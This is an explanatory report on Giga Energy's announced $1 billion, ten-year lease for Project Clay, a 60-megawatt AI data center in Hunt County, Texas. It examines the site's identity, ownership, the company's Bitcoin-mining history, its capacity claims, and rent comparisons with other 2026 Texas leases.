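# Giga Energy's $1 Billion Lease for an AI Data Center in Hunt County, Texas

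## The lease, the site and the terms needed to follow them

Project Clay is an AI data center under construction in Hunt County, Texas, northeast of Dallas. Its developer is Giga Energy, a private company based in Houston. On 17 November 2026 Giga announced that it had signed a 10-year lease on the site, worth about $1 billion. The tenant, which Giga has not named, is an AI cloud provider, a company that rents out computing on AI chips.

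A data center houses many computers, along with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Training and running AI models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which need far more power and cooling than an ordinary building can supply. Many companies that own such chips therefore rent a place to put them. Project Clay is a rental of this kind, and its 60 megawatts make it fairly small by the standards of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Hut 8, a data center developer from Miami, signed a $9.8 billion lease in July of that year for 352 megawatts at a single Texas campus.

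### What Giga announced

*Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026), a trade press article, gives the fullest account of the terms. It reports that the site covers roughly 30 acres, that construction began in July 2026, and that Giga expects the facility to be ready for service in spring 2027. Giga will develop, own and operate the facility, which means it finds the land, arranges the power, puts up the building and runs the power and cooling day to day, while the tenant pays rent. According to EnergyCapital HTX, a Houston energy news site, Project Clay is the first site to use GigaBase, Giga's system of factory-made power, cooling and computing modules.

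All of these terms, including the $1 billion value, come from Giga. No tenant has publicly confirmed them, and the lease is not public. If Giga were listed on a stock exchange, as Hut 8 is, it would answer to securities regulators for what it tells investors about large contracts, and the lack of confirmation would matter less.

The $1 billion total averages $100 million a year over ten years, but the published accounts do not show whether the rent rises over the term or includes the electricity. Giga broke ground in July and announced the lease in November, so either it began building before it had a customer, or the customer had signed earlier and neither disclosed it.

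### What the landlord supplies and what the tenant brings

A data center landlord provides more than land but less than a finished computer. Giga Energy's *Powered Land*, a sales page for its sites, lists a standard package that starts with access to high-voltage power, a working relationship with the local utility, fiber-optic connections and permits. Giga says land is easy to find but land with power is much harder, which explains why an electrical equipment maker would enter this business. The Information reported in a profile of the company that Giga was already selling transformers and switchgear, which step down and direct electricity, to other companies' data centers.

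Then comes the machinery. The product list in Giga Energy's *Build AI data centers faster* follows the electricity inward from the edge of the site:

- Switchgear takes in power from the utility at 24,900 or 35,000 volts and divides it among several circuits.
- Transformers lower the voltage, and switchboards pass the power on to the computing modules.
- Batteries carry the load in the gap between a grid failure and the moment the diesel generators take over.
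- Chillers send cooled water round a sealed loop of pipes to the computers and release the heat outdoors.

The landlord's responsibility normally ends at the rack, the steel cabinet that holds the servers. Giga offers cloud companies what it calls "rack-ready, turnkey capacity", meaning that a customer can install its machines and switch them on. The tenant brings the servers, the networking gear that connects them and, most importantly, the GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. It also brings the software and the paying customers.

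Hut 8's lease at its Beacon Point campus in Texas follows this pattern. Sriram (2026), in *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas*, reported that the client there would install the computing equipment itself. Published accounts of Project Clay do not state who buys the chips, and there is a little doubt because The Information describes Giga's own data centers as "Nvidia-based", after the leading maker of AI chips. But the rent suggests the usual split. Giga's rent is about $1.7 million per megawatt per year, compared with about $1.9 million at Hut 8's site, where the tenant supplies the equipment. AI chips generally cost more than the building around them, so a rent that also covered them would have to be much higher.

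TensorWave, an AI cloud provider, is an example of the tenant's type of business. It has leased a data center at Project Matador, a campus in Carson County, Texas. Its law firm, Foley & Lardner, describes the deal in *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease*. The landlord, Fermi America, supplies a turnkey facility designed to hold tens of thousands of AMD chips. TensorWave sells time on such chips to companies that want to train or run AI models but would rather not own the hardware. People in the industry often call newer specialist firms of this type neoclouds.

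Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They are much bigger than neoclouds, sell every kind of computing and build many of their own data centers. Giga described its tenant as an AI cloud provider and did not call it a hyperscaler, but Bacudo writes in the announcement that the site is meant to provide capacity for "hyperscale and AI cloud customers". The two statements could both be accurate, because neoclouds sometimes rent their chips to hyperscalers that have run short. A hyperscaler could therefore be renting from Giga's tenant, though nothing published shows that this is the case at Project Clay.

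### Sixty megawatts of what?

The industry sizes and prices data centers by power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. Power is measured in megawatts, or millions of watts. Utilities bill for the amount used over time in megawatt-hours, so a site drawing 60 megawatts for one hour uses 60 megawatt-hours. EnergyCapital HTX compares Project Clay's 60 megawatts with the demand of about 15,000 Texas households at the grid's peak, or 4 kilowatts per household. Its article describes the data center as providing that electricity, but the data center will consume it.

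A data center's megawatt figure can refer to either IT load or facility power, and the two differ enough to change any calculation that uses the figure. IT load is the power available to the computers alone. Facility power is all the power the site draws, including what the chillers, pumps and lights use and what the transformers and batteries lose as heat. Engineers divide facility power by IT load to get power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with a PUE of 1.0 would use no power for cooling and lose none as heat in its equipment, but real sites are always somewhat above that.

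Leases use both measures. Foley & Lardner give the size of TensorWave's site as 222 megawatts of "total facility power", while Hut 8 quotes its 352 megawatts as IT capacity. Hut 8 sometimes publishes both numbers. At its River Bend campus in Louisiana, the utility is to provide 330 megawatts to support 245 megawatts of computing for Fluidstack, another AI cloud firm, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Data Center*. That is about 1.35 megawatts from the grid for each megawatt of computing. Across all Hut 8's AI leases, Quartz reports 949 megawatts under contract and 1,330 megawatts of utility capacity, or 1.40 to one. Utility capacity is a maximum that includes some margin for the hottest days, and the average draw should be lower, so neither ratio is strictly a PUE.

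Giga gave a figure of 60 megawatts without saying whether it meant facility power or IT load. If it meant facility power, the tenant gets only 43 to 45 megawatts for its computers at Hut 8's ratios. If it meant IT load, the site needs about 81 to 84 megawatts from the grid. The difference of nearly 40 percent affects the price per megawatt, the strain on the local network and the number of chips the building can hold. Giga or its utility would have to publish a second figure to settle which reading is right.

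### Clay, Marl and BT Gateway

The land covered by the lease is hard to identify. Accounts of Giga's announcement give no street address, and the company used two names for the campus that day. EconoTimes, in *Giga Energy Secures About $1 Billion Lease for Texas AI Data Center* (2026), noted that a release from earlier on 17 November called it Project Marl. A later release and Giga's newsroom called it Project Clay. EconoTimes concluded that it is unclear from the announcements whether these are two projects or one project with a mistake in its paperwork.

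It is much more likely that the releases describe one project than two. Both described a 60-megawatt campus in Hunt County on the same lease terms. If Giga had signed two such leases on one day, it is hard to see why it wouldn't have announced the $2 billion total. Marl is a lime-rich, clayey earth, so the two names do seem to follow a single naming scheme, but this doesn't help much because a company might use such a scheme for sister sites or might replace one code name with another before publication.

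A third name, "BT Gateway Data Center", appears in a state registration. Texas requires the owners of most sizable building projects to register them with its Department of Licensing and Regulation so that specialists can check the plans for access by people with disabilities. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists the project, in an entry dated 23 June 2026, at 4989 County Road 2656, Royse City, in Hunt County. The project is a new 100,000-square-foot building with an estimated cost of $384 million, and work is scheduled from 1 August 2026 to 12 February 2027. The funding is private and does not come from the tenant, who is listed as "Not Assigned".

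Whoever files an entry of this kind supplies the figures in advance, and nobody audits them. The entry is not a building permit or a land title. The tenant field is especially weak evidence, because EconoTimes still reported it as "Not Assigned" after Giga had announced its tenant. But the entry gives an address, a cost and dates that did not come from Giga's publicity, which makes it valuable if BT Gateway and Project Clay are the same place.

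Giga Energy confirms half of that in *Hunt County BT Gateway Data Center*, a page written for local residents. The page presents BT Gateway as the company's own project but does not include the names Clay or Marl. Its details can be compared with those in the announcement.

| | Project Clay, as announced | BT Gateway, on Giga's page for residents |
|---|---|---|
| County | Hunt | Hunt |
| Area | About 30 acres | 30 acres |
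| Start of work | July 2026 | July 2026 (site grading) |
| Opening | Spring 2027 | By mid-2027 |
| Construction jobs | About 300 | More than 300 |
| Permanent jobs | 24 | 20 to 24 |
| Salaries | $116,000 to $180,000 | $116,000 to $180,000 |
| Yearly water use | That of two homes | That of two households |
| Source of power | Underused capacity, on dedicated infrastructure | Unused capacity of Farmers Electric, on dedicated feeds |
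| Building system | GigaBase | GigaBase |
| Capacity | 60 megawatts | Not given |

The details of BT Gateway and Project Clay match closely, but some rows are weaker evidence than they seem that the two are the same site. Staff numbers, pay and water use follow from the building's design, so they would match wherever Giga put up the same GigaBase building, and a press office would probably reuse the wording too. The matching county, acreage and month for the first earthworks are stronger evidence. The GigaBase row is also some evidence, since EnergyCapital HTX describes Project Clay as the first site to use the system. If BT Gateway were somewhere else, Giga would have to be building two GigaBase campuses of the same size in one county, both begun in July, while telling residents about only one of them.

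A few details fit less well. "Mid-2027" is less precise than "spring 2027", though the two overlap. EnergyCapital HTX puts Project Clay about 55 miles northeast of Dallas, but Royse City is only about 30 miles from Dallas. The 55-mile figure is closer to the distance to Greenville, the county seat, so the most likely explanation is that someone measured to the middle of Hunt County without knowing the address. The missing megawatt figure matters more, because capacity is the one number that would firmly link the resident page to the lease.

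Giga also has other sites nearby, so a mention of a Giga data center near Royse City does not by itself identify the leased one. The company's Powered Land page lists a 40-megawatt "Project Royse," presumably named after Royse City, and a "Project Lavon" of the same size. Data Center Map's *Project Lavon*, a directory entry, places the second in the town of Lavon, also in the Dallas area. Giga lists both as energized, meaning they already have power, while Project Clay was still under construction in November.

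Together, the matches make it very probable that BT Gateway is Project Clay, but no published source states this. EconoTimes examined both the announcement and the state entry and declined to connect them. The $384 million cost, the February completion date and the tax estimate on the resident page are all for BT Gateway, so they can be used to check Giga's claims about Project Clay only if the two are the same project.

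### Belltown Power and the name of the owner

Giga says it will own the campus, but the state register first listed a different owner. The entry that the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation registered on 23 June 2026 named BT Gateway Data Center LLC as the owner, with an office suite in Farmers Branch, a suburb of Dallas, as its address. By the time EconoTimes consulted the entry in November, it listed Giga AFM LLC as the owner. The registration date was unchanged, so someone appears to have amended the entry in between.

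Oladimeji (2026), in *Plans Filed for 100,000 sq ft Data Center Near Dallas, Texas*, reported in July that BT Gateway Data Center LLC shares its Farmers Branch address with Belltown Power, a renewable energy developer with more than 3 gigawatts (3,000 megawatts) of projects running or in development. In 2025 Belltown also announced plans for six data center sites in Texas totaling 1.425 gigawatts, and by July 2026 it listed ten sites totaling 4.1 gigawatts, mostly around Dallas and Fort Worth. The largest that Oladimeji describes is Project Kahla, a proposed 1.5-gigawatt campus on 900 acres in Leon County with its own gas-fired power. Belltown had reportedly considered a second location in Hunt County, at Quinlan, but withdrew the application earlier in 2026, according to a local opposition group.

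A shared address suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The initials and the line of business also fit. The most natural reading is that Belltown found the land near Royse City, began securing the power, set up a company to hold the project and then passed it to Giga. This division of labor would be ordinary, since developers of wind and solar farms spend years acquiring land and negotiating with utilities, and a data center site requires the same skills. At 60 megawatts, BT Gateway would also be small for Belltown, whose ten listed sites average about 410 megawatts, and that might have made it easy to give up.

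If this is what happened, it does not quite fit Giga's account. Giga tells residents that they are dealing with one accountable team, "from the first environmental study to day-to-day operations", and that it commissioned three environmental studies before breaking ground. Yet when Oladimeji reported the plans on 8 July, they were still in the name of a company at Belltown's address, and grading was due to begin that month. Giga's account could still be true if it had taken charge well before anyone updated the register, or if it bought BT Gateway Data Center LLC outright and kept the name for a while.

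Neither Giga nor Belltown appears to have announced a sale, so the price is unknown. It is also unknown whether Belltown kept a share in the project or a claim on its future income. The November entry is consistent with Giga's statement that it owns the campus, but proof of title would have to come from Hunt County's deed records.

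## Giga Energy's move from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers

Giga has built housing for computers that use a lot of electricity since 2019, and for most of that time the computers mined Bitcoin. Mining companies use their machines to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new coins. A machine's location doesn't affect how much Bitcoin it produces, so mining companies go where electricity is cheapest.

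Giga Energy's founders, Brent Whitehead and Matt Lohstroh, found cheap power for Bitcoin mining at oil wells. At Texas A&M University, Lohstroh studied finance and Whitehead studied industrial distribution, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *How two former students started mining bitcoin fueled by flared natural gas* (2022). A CNBC report from the same year, republished by NBC Connecticut, has the fullest account of how they started. Oil drillers often strike natural gas as well, and if there is no pipeline nearby, they may burn it off, or flare it. Lohstroh suggested buying a mining container from Upstream Data, a Canadian manufacturer, and connecting it to a gas well. Whitehead came from an oil and gas family, and the two invested their savings from mowing lawns and landscaping.

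At each site a generator burns the waste gas and powers a shipping container full of miners. Crusoe Energy Systems, a company in the same business, estimates that this cuts emissions by about 63 percent compared with flaring. Giga grew slowly at first. It had 35 machines running when the pandemic stopped its sales meetings, and larger oil companies took an interest only after Bitcoin passed $20,000 in December 2020. By 2022 Giga had 11 employees and deals with more than 20 oil and gas companies.

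Giga also began to act as a landlord. FF News' *LM Funding America, Inc. Signs Contract with GIGA Corporation* describes a 2023 agreement for Giga to host 1,080 mining machines at a flare-gas site for LM Funding, a listed company. LM Funding owned the machines and Giga provided the site and power, which is roughly how an AI data center lease works.

### From mining containers to transformers

Lohstroh says Giga moved into manufacturing because he and Whitehead had trouble equipping their own mines. In *Giga Energy*, an interview with the business site Pulse 2.0, he recalled long waits for equipment, suppliers who didn't coordinate and contractors who disappeared after finishing a job. Giga responded by making the equipment itself and then selling it. It now makes transformers in Houston and switchboards in the Los Angeles area.

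This is the company's own account, which Lohstroh gave years later. The 2022 CNBC report doesn't mention equipment shortages. At the time, the founders described skeptical oil companies and a low Bitcoin price as their obstacles. But Giga did begin manufacturing early. A 2023 conference biography, pretalx's *Brent Whitehead*, describes Giga as a flare-gas mining company that built its own generators and data centers.

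Giga turned to AI later than its current publicity might suggest. In March 2024 the company was still expanding its mining business, with a 2-megawatt project on an Argentine gas field, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reposted. Oladimeji (2025) reported in August that Compass Mining had switched on a 10-megawatt Bitcoin site in Texas using Giga's containers. Giga's December 2025 release announcing a new Houston factory focused on AI, utilities and renewable energy and did not mention Bitcoin.

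Giga Energy changed some of its products less than it changed how it publicized them. Its *Giga Box Air* product page once offered a "plug & play air-cooled bitcoin mining container". In *About Us*, last updated in April 2026, the company describes the Giga Box Air as "air-cooled compute" and the founders' first mines as "modular data centers".

### What a miner has and what it lacks

A miner's most valuable asset for AI is often its connection to the grid. Getting a connection can take years, and a miner that already has one can offer the power to a customer that pays more. The Energy Mag's *Big Digital, 10NetZero Acquire Texas AI Data Center Site for $10 Million* (2026) lists Texas's many former and prospective mining sites among the reasons AI developers go there. Hut 8, another Bitcoin miner turned AI landlord, describes mining in *Our Platform* as a "transitional load" that earns money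 from a site early on. Miners also know how to negotiate with utilities, and Giga makes some of the scarce electrical equipment that data centers need.

Not all of this applies to Giga. Its first sites were at gas wells, often remote ones, and a container running on waste gas has no grid connection that a data center could reuse. Project Clay is also a new building, not a converted mine, on land that Giga probably took over from Belltown Power. Giga therefore brings mostly equipment and experience from its mining years to Hunt County.

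Reliability is the hardest thing for a miner to add. A mine that loses power for an hour loses an hour's coins, and some grid operators will pay it to switch off when electricity is short. Giga Energy's *Giga Power Systems* offers a service for this to "flexible load data centers and bitcoin mining operations". It advertises up to $80,000 per megawatt per year in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid covering part of the central United States. That may be good money for a miner, but an AI landlord has little reason to risk its rent for it, since it is under 5 percent of the $1.7 million per megawatt that Project Clay should earn in rent.

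AI customers usually want their machines running all the time. A developer planning both mining and AI data centers told S&P Global that mining sites could vary their power use with a power plant's output, while AI training sites would run "pretty much consistently". AI sites therefore need batteries, generators and spare equipment that many mines do without. For example, Hut 8's 205-megawatt Vega mine has modern liquid cooling, but Digitalisation World's *Hut 8 energises Vega Data Center* describes it as a Tier I facility, the lowest of four grades in the industry's usual ranking of reliability.

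Bitcoin mines and AI data centers also differ in cooling. Fans are enough for many mining containers, but the newest AI chips are packed so closely that air cannot remove the heat fast enough, so operators have to bring liquid to the racks. Giga has some experience with this, since it also sells a liquid-cooled container, the Giga Box Hydro.

The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* contrasts Bitcoin's volatile income with 15-year leases to hyperscalers that have investment-grade credit. Lenders can plan around such a lease, unlike the price of Bitcoin. Giga now has a long lease too, but it runs for ten years rather than 15, and nobody outside the deal can check the tenant's credit.

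Giga has also hired for the skills it lacked. Giga Energy (2026) announced in May that Angad Sandhu, previously a director of data center infrastructure at Google, had become its chief technology officer. The announcement came about two months before work began at Project Clay.

### How much of the 175 megawatts served AI?

Giga bases its claim to experience as a developer mainly on 175 megawatts of data centers. It has not published how much of that capacity served mining and how much served AI, but its statements suggest that most, and perhaps all, of it served mining.

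The best evidence is Lohstroh's interview with Pulse 2.0, which appears to date from 2026. He described the 175 megawatts as "flexible-load data-center sites", Giga's term for computing that can switch off on request. He also said that Giga had recently signed its first AI colocation deal, in which it rents out space and power for a customer's own machines, and that this opened "an entirely new line of business". If the first such deal was recent, AI tenants are very unlikely to have filled the sites that were already running.

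That first deal may have been Project Clay. Giga will build, own and operate the Hunt County site, which matches the colocation terms on its page *AI colocation for immediate compute capacity*. But the page offers space from 8.4 megawatts upward, so the deal could equally have been much smaller.

Giga also markets its existing sites for AI use. Its Powered Land page lists "175+ MW" as energized and describes the energized sites as ready for a customer's "next AI build", which suggests that they are not already full of AI chips.

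The Information reported in March 2026, however, that Giga builds its own AI data centers with Nvidia chips, so a few megawatts of AI may have been running by then. They cannot have added much, because Giga gave the same total in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026.

The split between Bitcoin mining and AI can't be calculated from an older figure for Giga's mining containers. CryptoRank's *Texas mining firm Giga Energy expands operations to Argentina* put those containers at 150 megawatts in 2024, and subtracting them would leave 25 megawatts for AI. But the containers were "deployed all over the world", and Giga had probably sold many of them to other companies, as it did for the Compass site.

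Even the meaning of the 175 megawatts is unclear. Giga has variously described it as capacity that it developed, built, energized and operates. These are different things, since a developer can build a site and sell it, or connect a site to the grid before any computers arrive. Giga claims only 175 megawatts across 15 sites, but *About Us* lists 14 projects of 10 to 40 megawatts each, which total 319 megawatts, and the ten projects in Giga Energy's *Site Development and Origination* total 206 megawatts. Both lists must therefore include projects that are unfinished or only planned. One project, a 20-megawatt site near Wallis, Texas, is a proposal.

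At 60 megawatts, Project Clay is 50% larger than the biggest earlier projects on Giga's lists, which are 40 megawatts each. Giga's 15 sites average under 12 megawatts, so Project Clay is about five times the average size and equal to a third of everything Giga says it has built. It must also be more reliable than a Bitcoin mine. Giga advertises that it can build AI sites in nine months, but it doesn't give the start and opening dates of any finished AI site, which would be needed to check this.

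### Gigawatts of equipment

The larger figures in Giga's publicity, given in gigawatts (GW), are for equipment. They have changed greatly in a short time, while the data center figures have hardly changed.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment delivered | Over 1.8 GW | Over 6.5 GW | Over 7 GW |
| Data center sites | 175 MW | 175 MW | Over 175 MW |
| Planned sites | 500 MW | Over 500 MW | Over 500 MW |
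| Houston transformers per year | Over 1,000 and over 3,000 | Not given | Over 1,000 |

By September, Giga claimed about 40 times as many megawatts of equipment as of data center capacity. A transformer's rating is the most power it can pass, and the same power goes through several pieces of equipment in turn, so adding up the ratings can count it more than once. A 60-megawatt data center might have 60 megawatts each of large transformers, smaller transformers and switchboards, which a manufacturer could report as 180 megawatts delivered, before counting any spares. Giga has not explained its method.

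Giga also sells much of its equipment to projects in which it has no other role. Its customers include data centers, solar farms and factories, and Lohstroh told The Information that CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, uses some of Giga's equipment. Bacudo reports Giga's claim to have delivered "gigawatts of sites and critical infrastructure", but this is true only of the infrastructure, since the sites total less than a fifth of a gigawatt.

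The increase from 1.8 to 6.5 gigawatts is unlikely to reflect sales alone. Giga would have had to deliver 4.7 gigawatts in about four months, more than two and a half times what it had delivered in the previous six years. The revenue figures also make this unlikely. In March 2026, Lohstroh put lifetime revenue at more than $270 million and 2025 revenue at more than $150 million, which leaves roughly $120 million for all other years and the first weeks of 2026. A surge in deliveries between mid-March and the end of April could explain part of the gap, but it is more likely that Giga changed how it counts or that the December figure was out of date.

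Both transformer figures come from the release in which Giga Energy (2025) announced its 60,000-square-foot Houston factory. The subheading gives production as more than 1,000 transformers a year, while the text describes it "scaling to more than 3,000 units annually", or 15 gigawatts. The most likely explanation is that 1,000 was the initial rate and 3,000 the eventual one, because the release also describes the workforce growing from 25 to nearly 100. In September, Giga Energy's homepage still listed the factory's capacity as "1000+".

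Both figures are capacities, and actual output may be well below them. Fifteen gigawatts from 3,000 units is 5 megawatts per transformer. At that size, even 1,000 transformers a year would add about 2 gigawatts in five months, but Giga's total rose by only about half a gigawatt between April and September. The factory may have been running well below capacity or making smaller units, or Giga may not have updated its website.

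Giga's $150 million in annual sales and a customer like CoreWeave show that Giga can make electrical equipment, and Project Clay needs plenty of it. But the sales are weak evidence that Giga can finish and run a 60-megawatt AI data center.

### A company with very little outside capital

According to The Information, Giga had paid for its growth mostly from sales, and by March 2026 had raised only $3.4 million in equity and less than $5 million in debt. Its investors are hard to identify. Bitcoin Products' *Giga Energy*, an entry in a directory of mining services, lists Ten31, a Bitcoin investment firm, as an investor, but this is a weak source and nothing from Giga confirms it.

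Giga's revenue grew fast, but the company has given two different figures for 2021. Lohstroh told Pulse 2.0 that revenue that year was $800,000, which would make the 2025 figure nearly 190 times higher. But in 2022 Giga told CNBC that its 2021 revenue was more than $4 million, which would make the increase about 38 times. Texas A&M Engineering wrote of $4 million "worth of Bitcoin" mined, so the higher figure may include coins that went to Giga's partners. All of these numbers come from the company. Lohstroh says Giga is working toward a stock market listing in the long term, which would require it to publish audited accounts.

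Project Clay is too big for Giga to fund the way it funded its earlier projects. If it is the same project as BT Gateway, its estimated cost is $384 million, which is more than all the revenue Giga had reported by March 2026 and more than 45 times the capital it had raised. The published accounts of the lease name no lender or investor. Developers in this position usually borrow against the signed lease, and how much they can borrow depends heavily on the rent and the tenant's credit.

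## How the $1 billion price compares

How much Giga can borrow against its lease depends first on the rent. A total such as $1 billion is a poor guide to whether the rent is high or low, because it grows with the size of the building and the length of the lease. Data center landlords therefore usually quote rent per kilowatt per month. Giga's average of $100 million a year for 60 megawatts is $1.67 million per megawatt per year, or about $139 per kilowatt per month.

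The calculated rent is approximate. Bacudo gives the lease's value as $1 billion, but EconoTimes gives it as "about" $1 billion. If the value is between $950 million and $1.05 billion, the rent is between $132 and $146.

A much larger uncertainty is whether the 60 megawatts is IT load or facility power. If it is facility power, a PUE of 1.3 would leave about 46 megawatts for the computers, and the tenant would pay about $181 per kilowatt of IT load.

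### What the headline total hides

Long leases often raise the rent every year. If Giga's rent rises by 3 percent a year and still totals $1 billion over ten years, the first year's rent is about $87 million and the tenth year's is about $114 million. The first-year price would then be $121 per kilowatt per month instead of $139. This matters to a developer that has borrowed to build, because repayments may start soon after the site opens, when the rent is lowest.

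The total also counts a dollar due in 2036 the same as a dollar today. Investors correct for this by discounting, or reducing each future payment by a yearly rate that reflects the risk and the return available elsewhere. At 8 percent, ten year-end payments of $100 million are worth about $671 million today. If the rent starts at about $87 million and rises by 3 percent a year, the payments are worth about $659 million.

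The right discount rate depends mostly on how safe the rent is. In June, Hut 8 (2026) sold $4.25 billion of notes at 6.129 percent to pay for the first building at Beacon Point, where the tenant has a credit rating of AA− or higher, which few companies have. Giga's ten payments would be worth about $732 million at Hut 8's rate and about $565 million at 12 percent. Lenders would probably want more than 6.129 percent from Giga because it has a shorter record as a landlord and its tenant is unnamed.

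Renewal options can inflate a lease's headline value. Hut 8 (2026) valued its first Beacon Point lease at $9.8 billion over 15 years, and at up to $25.1 billion if the tenant uses all three of its five-year renewal options. The larger number assumes the same rent rising by 3 percent a year for 30 years, but the tenant has not promised to pay for the last 15. Giga's $1 billion appears to cover only the ten-year term. With 3 percent annual increases and two five-year renewal options, Giga could have announced the same lease as worth up to $2.3 billion.

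Finally, a lease's total value doesn't show who pays the running costs. In a triple-net lease, the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, and data center tenants with such leases usually pay for their electricity as well. The landlord then keeps nearly all the rent. In a gross lease, the landlord pays these costs out of the rent, so the same total is worth less to it.

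Electricity makes the biggest difference. A site drawing 60 megawatts around the clock uses about 526,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $26 million at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. If Giga had to pay this out of its $100 million a year, the rent for the building itself would be only about $102 per kilowatt per month.

A lease can also be take-or-pay, which means the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the capacity. This protects the landlord if the tenant's own customers leave. Asher Genoot, Hut 8's chief executive, told Reuters that the first Beacon Point lease is both triple-net and take-or-pay, as Sriram reported. He added that the tenant has no right of "termination for convenience", so it cannot leave early just because its plans have changed. If it could, the landlord might collect only a few years' rent instead of the 15-year total.

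For Project Clay, Giga has not disclosed:

- whether the lease is triple-net, gross or something in between
- whether the rent rises, and by how much
- who pays for electricity
- whether the tenant must pay for capacity it does not use
- whether the tenant can leave early or renew
- when the rent starts, and what happens if Giga delivers late

Private companies seldom publish such terms, so their absence is not a sign of a bad lease. But without them, contracts of very different value could all be described as $1 billion leases.

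### Comparing Project Clay with other leases from 2026

Brokers' surveys of data center rents usually quote prices for blocks of a few hundred kilowatts, so other large leases are a better comparison for Project Clay. Two of the best documented are also in Texas.

The first is Hut 8's lease of 352 megawatts of IT load at Beacon Point. At $9.8 billion over 15 years, the rent averages about $155 per kilowatt per month. In its release, Hut 8 confirms the lease type and the 3 percent annual increase. It also says it expects $9.8 billion in net operating income, which is rent minus any running costs the tenant does not reimburse. That equals the whole value of the lease, so Hut 8 expects the tenant to cover essentially all the running costs.

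In July, Hut 8 (2026) announced a second Beacon Point lease for the same capacity and the same total. This suggests that the first price was not a one-off, but it adds little independent evidence about market prices because the tenant is the same and the terms are nearly identical.

The second Texas comparison is TensorWave's lease from Fermi America at Project Matador. TensorWave's law firm, Foley & Lardner, valued the lease at about $6.5 billion over 15 years. For 222 megawatts of facility power, that averages about $163 per kilowatt per month.

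CleanSpark, another Bitcoin miner that has moved into AI, expects about $6.6 billion over 20 years from leasing a data center in Sandersville, Georgia, to a large technology company, according to Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*. The site will have 175 megawatts of IT load, so the price averages about $157 per kilowatt per month.

| Lease | Value | Years | Capacity | Average rent per kW per month | Rent per kW of IT load, assuming a PUE of 1.3 |
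|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giga, Project Clay | $1.0 billion | 10 | 60 MW, type not stated | $139 | $139 or $181 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point | $9.8 billion | 15 | 352 MW of IT load | $155 | $155 |
| Fermi America, Project Matador | $6.5 billion | 15 | 222 MW of facility power | $163 | $211 |
| CleanSpark, Sandersville | $6.6 billion | 20 | 175 MW of IT load | $157 | $157 |

Giga's $139 per kilowatt is the lowest average in the table, but much of the gap comes from differences in lease length. With annual increases, the last five years of a 15-year lease are the most expensive and raise its average. Hut 8's rent should start at about $125 per kilowatt and reach about $189 in the fifteenth year. Over its first ten years it averages about $143, only 3 percent more than Giga's.

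Giga's tenant is paying almost the same as Hut 8's if the 60 megawatts is IT load, and $181, or about 26 percent more over the same number of years, if it is facility power. Both are believable. A small AI cloud provider would normally have to pay more than a company with one of the highest credit ratings, because the landlord takes more risk. Project Clay is also due to open in spring 2027, while Hut 8 expects to hand over its first data hall in the third quarter of that year, and a tenant short of computing may pay extra for a few months' head start. So we can't tell from the price which kind of megawatt Giga meant.

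Even IT load can change at the same site. Hut 8 first designed its Beacon Point building for 224 megawatts of computing, then redesigned it for a newer generation of Nvidia equipment and reached 352 megawatts on the same land and utility capacity. A landlord that collects the same rent for a denser building will report a lower price per kilowatt.

The Fermi lease is the hardest to compare. Fermi has been borrowing to buy turbines, so it may be supplying more than a building. If TensorWave's payments also cover the cost of generating electricity, the $163 includes a cost that Hut 8's $155 does not. Foley & Lardner does not say whether the $6.5 billion includes power.

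TensorWave is also less certain to pay that price. Although Foley & Lardner call the lease binding, Fermi (2026) announced in September that the two companies had moved its closing date to 31 October while they kept discussing a guaranty. *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal* (Holloway, 2026) reported in October that the chipmaker AMD would back the project's first phase. But on 5 December, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) still listed Project Matador among the deals awaiting a condition, and described the project's support as a non-binding letter of intent. Cape Fear Advisors is a small newsletter, so this is not conclusive. Still, Hut 8's price deserves more weight, because investors have lent $4.25 billion against it.

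### What the $384 million probably covers

The developer's return depends on the cost of building as well as the rent. The only published cost figure for Project Clay is the $384 million in the state's entry for BT Gateway, which is very probably the same site. For 60 megawatts, that is $6.4 million per megawatt.

The entry from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation gives an estimated cost of $384 million, with no breakdown. For a building of 100,000 square feet, that is $3,840 per square foot. Giga describes the building as pre-engineered metal, and a bare metal building would cost a small fraction of that, so the estimate must include much of the electrical and cooling equipment.

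The $1 billion price almost certainly leaves out the AI chips, because enough chips to use 60 megawatts would normally cost well over $1 billion. The entry also records that the tenant is not providing the funds, which is consistent with a landlord's budget for the building and its machinery.

Several other costs may or may not be included. Giga may have paid Belltown Power for the project, and it has to pay for the land and for interest during construction. Giga Energy's *BT Gateway Data Center* also lists dedicated power feeds, upgrades to the local grid and road repairs as costs the company is paying. A person registering a building for an accessibility check would have little reason to include all of these.

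Other developers' costs suggest that the estimate is incomplete or that Giga builds unusually cheaply. Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Q1 2026 earnings summary* reports that Hut 8 expects to spend $9 million to $11 million per megawatt at Beacon Point. The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* reports that CleanSpark estimates $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of IT load. Hut 8's borrowing supports its estimate. Its $4.25 billion of notes come to about $12 million per megawatt of IT load, but they also pay for a substation, fees and a reserve for debt payments.

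At Hut 8's costs, 60 megawatts of IT load would cost $540 million to $660 million, far more than the filed estimate of $384 million. If Giga meant 60 megawatts of facility power, the site would have about 46 megawatts of IT load and cost $415 million to $508 million, which would put the filed estimate only slightly below the range. This is only weak evidence that Giga meant facility power, because a preliminary estimate that leaves out several large items would also look low.

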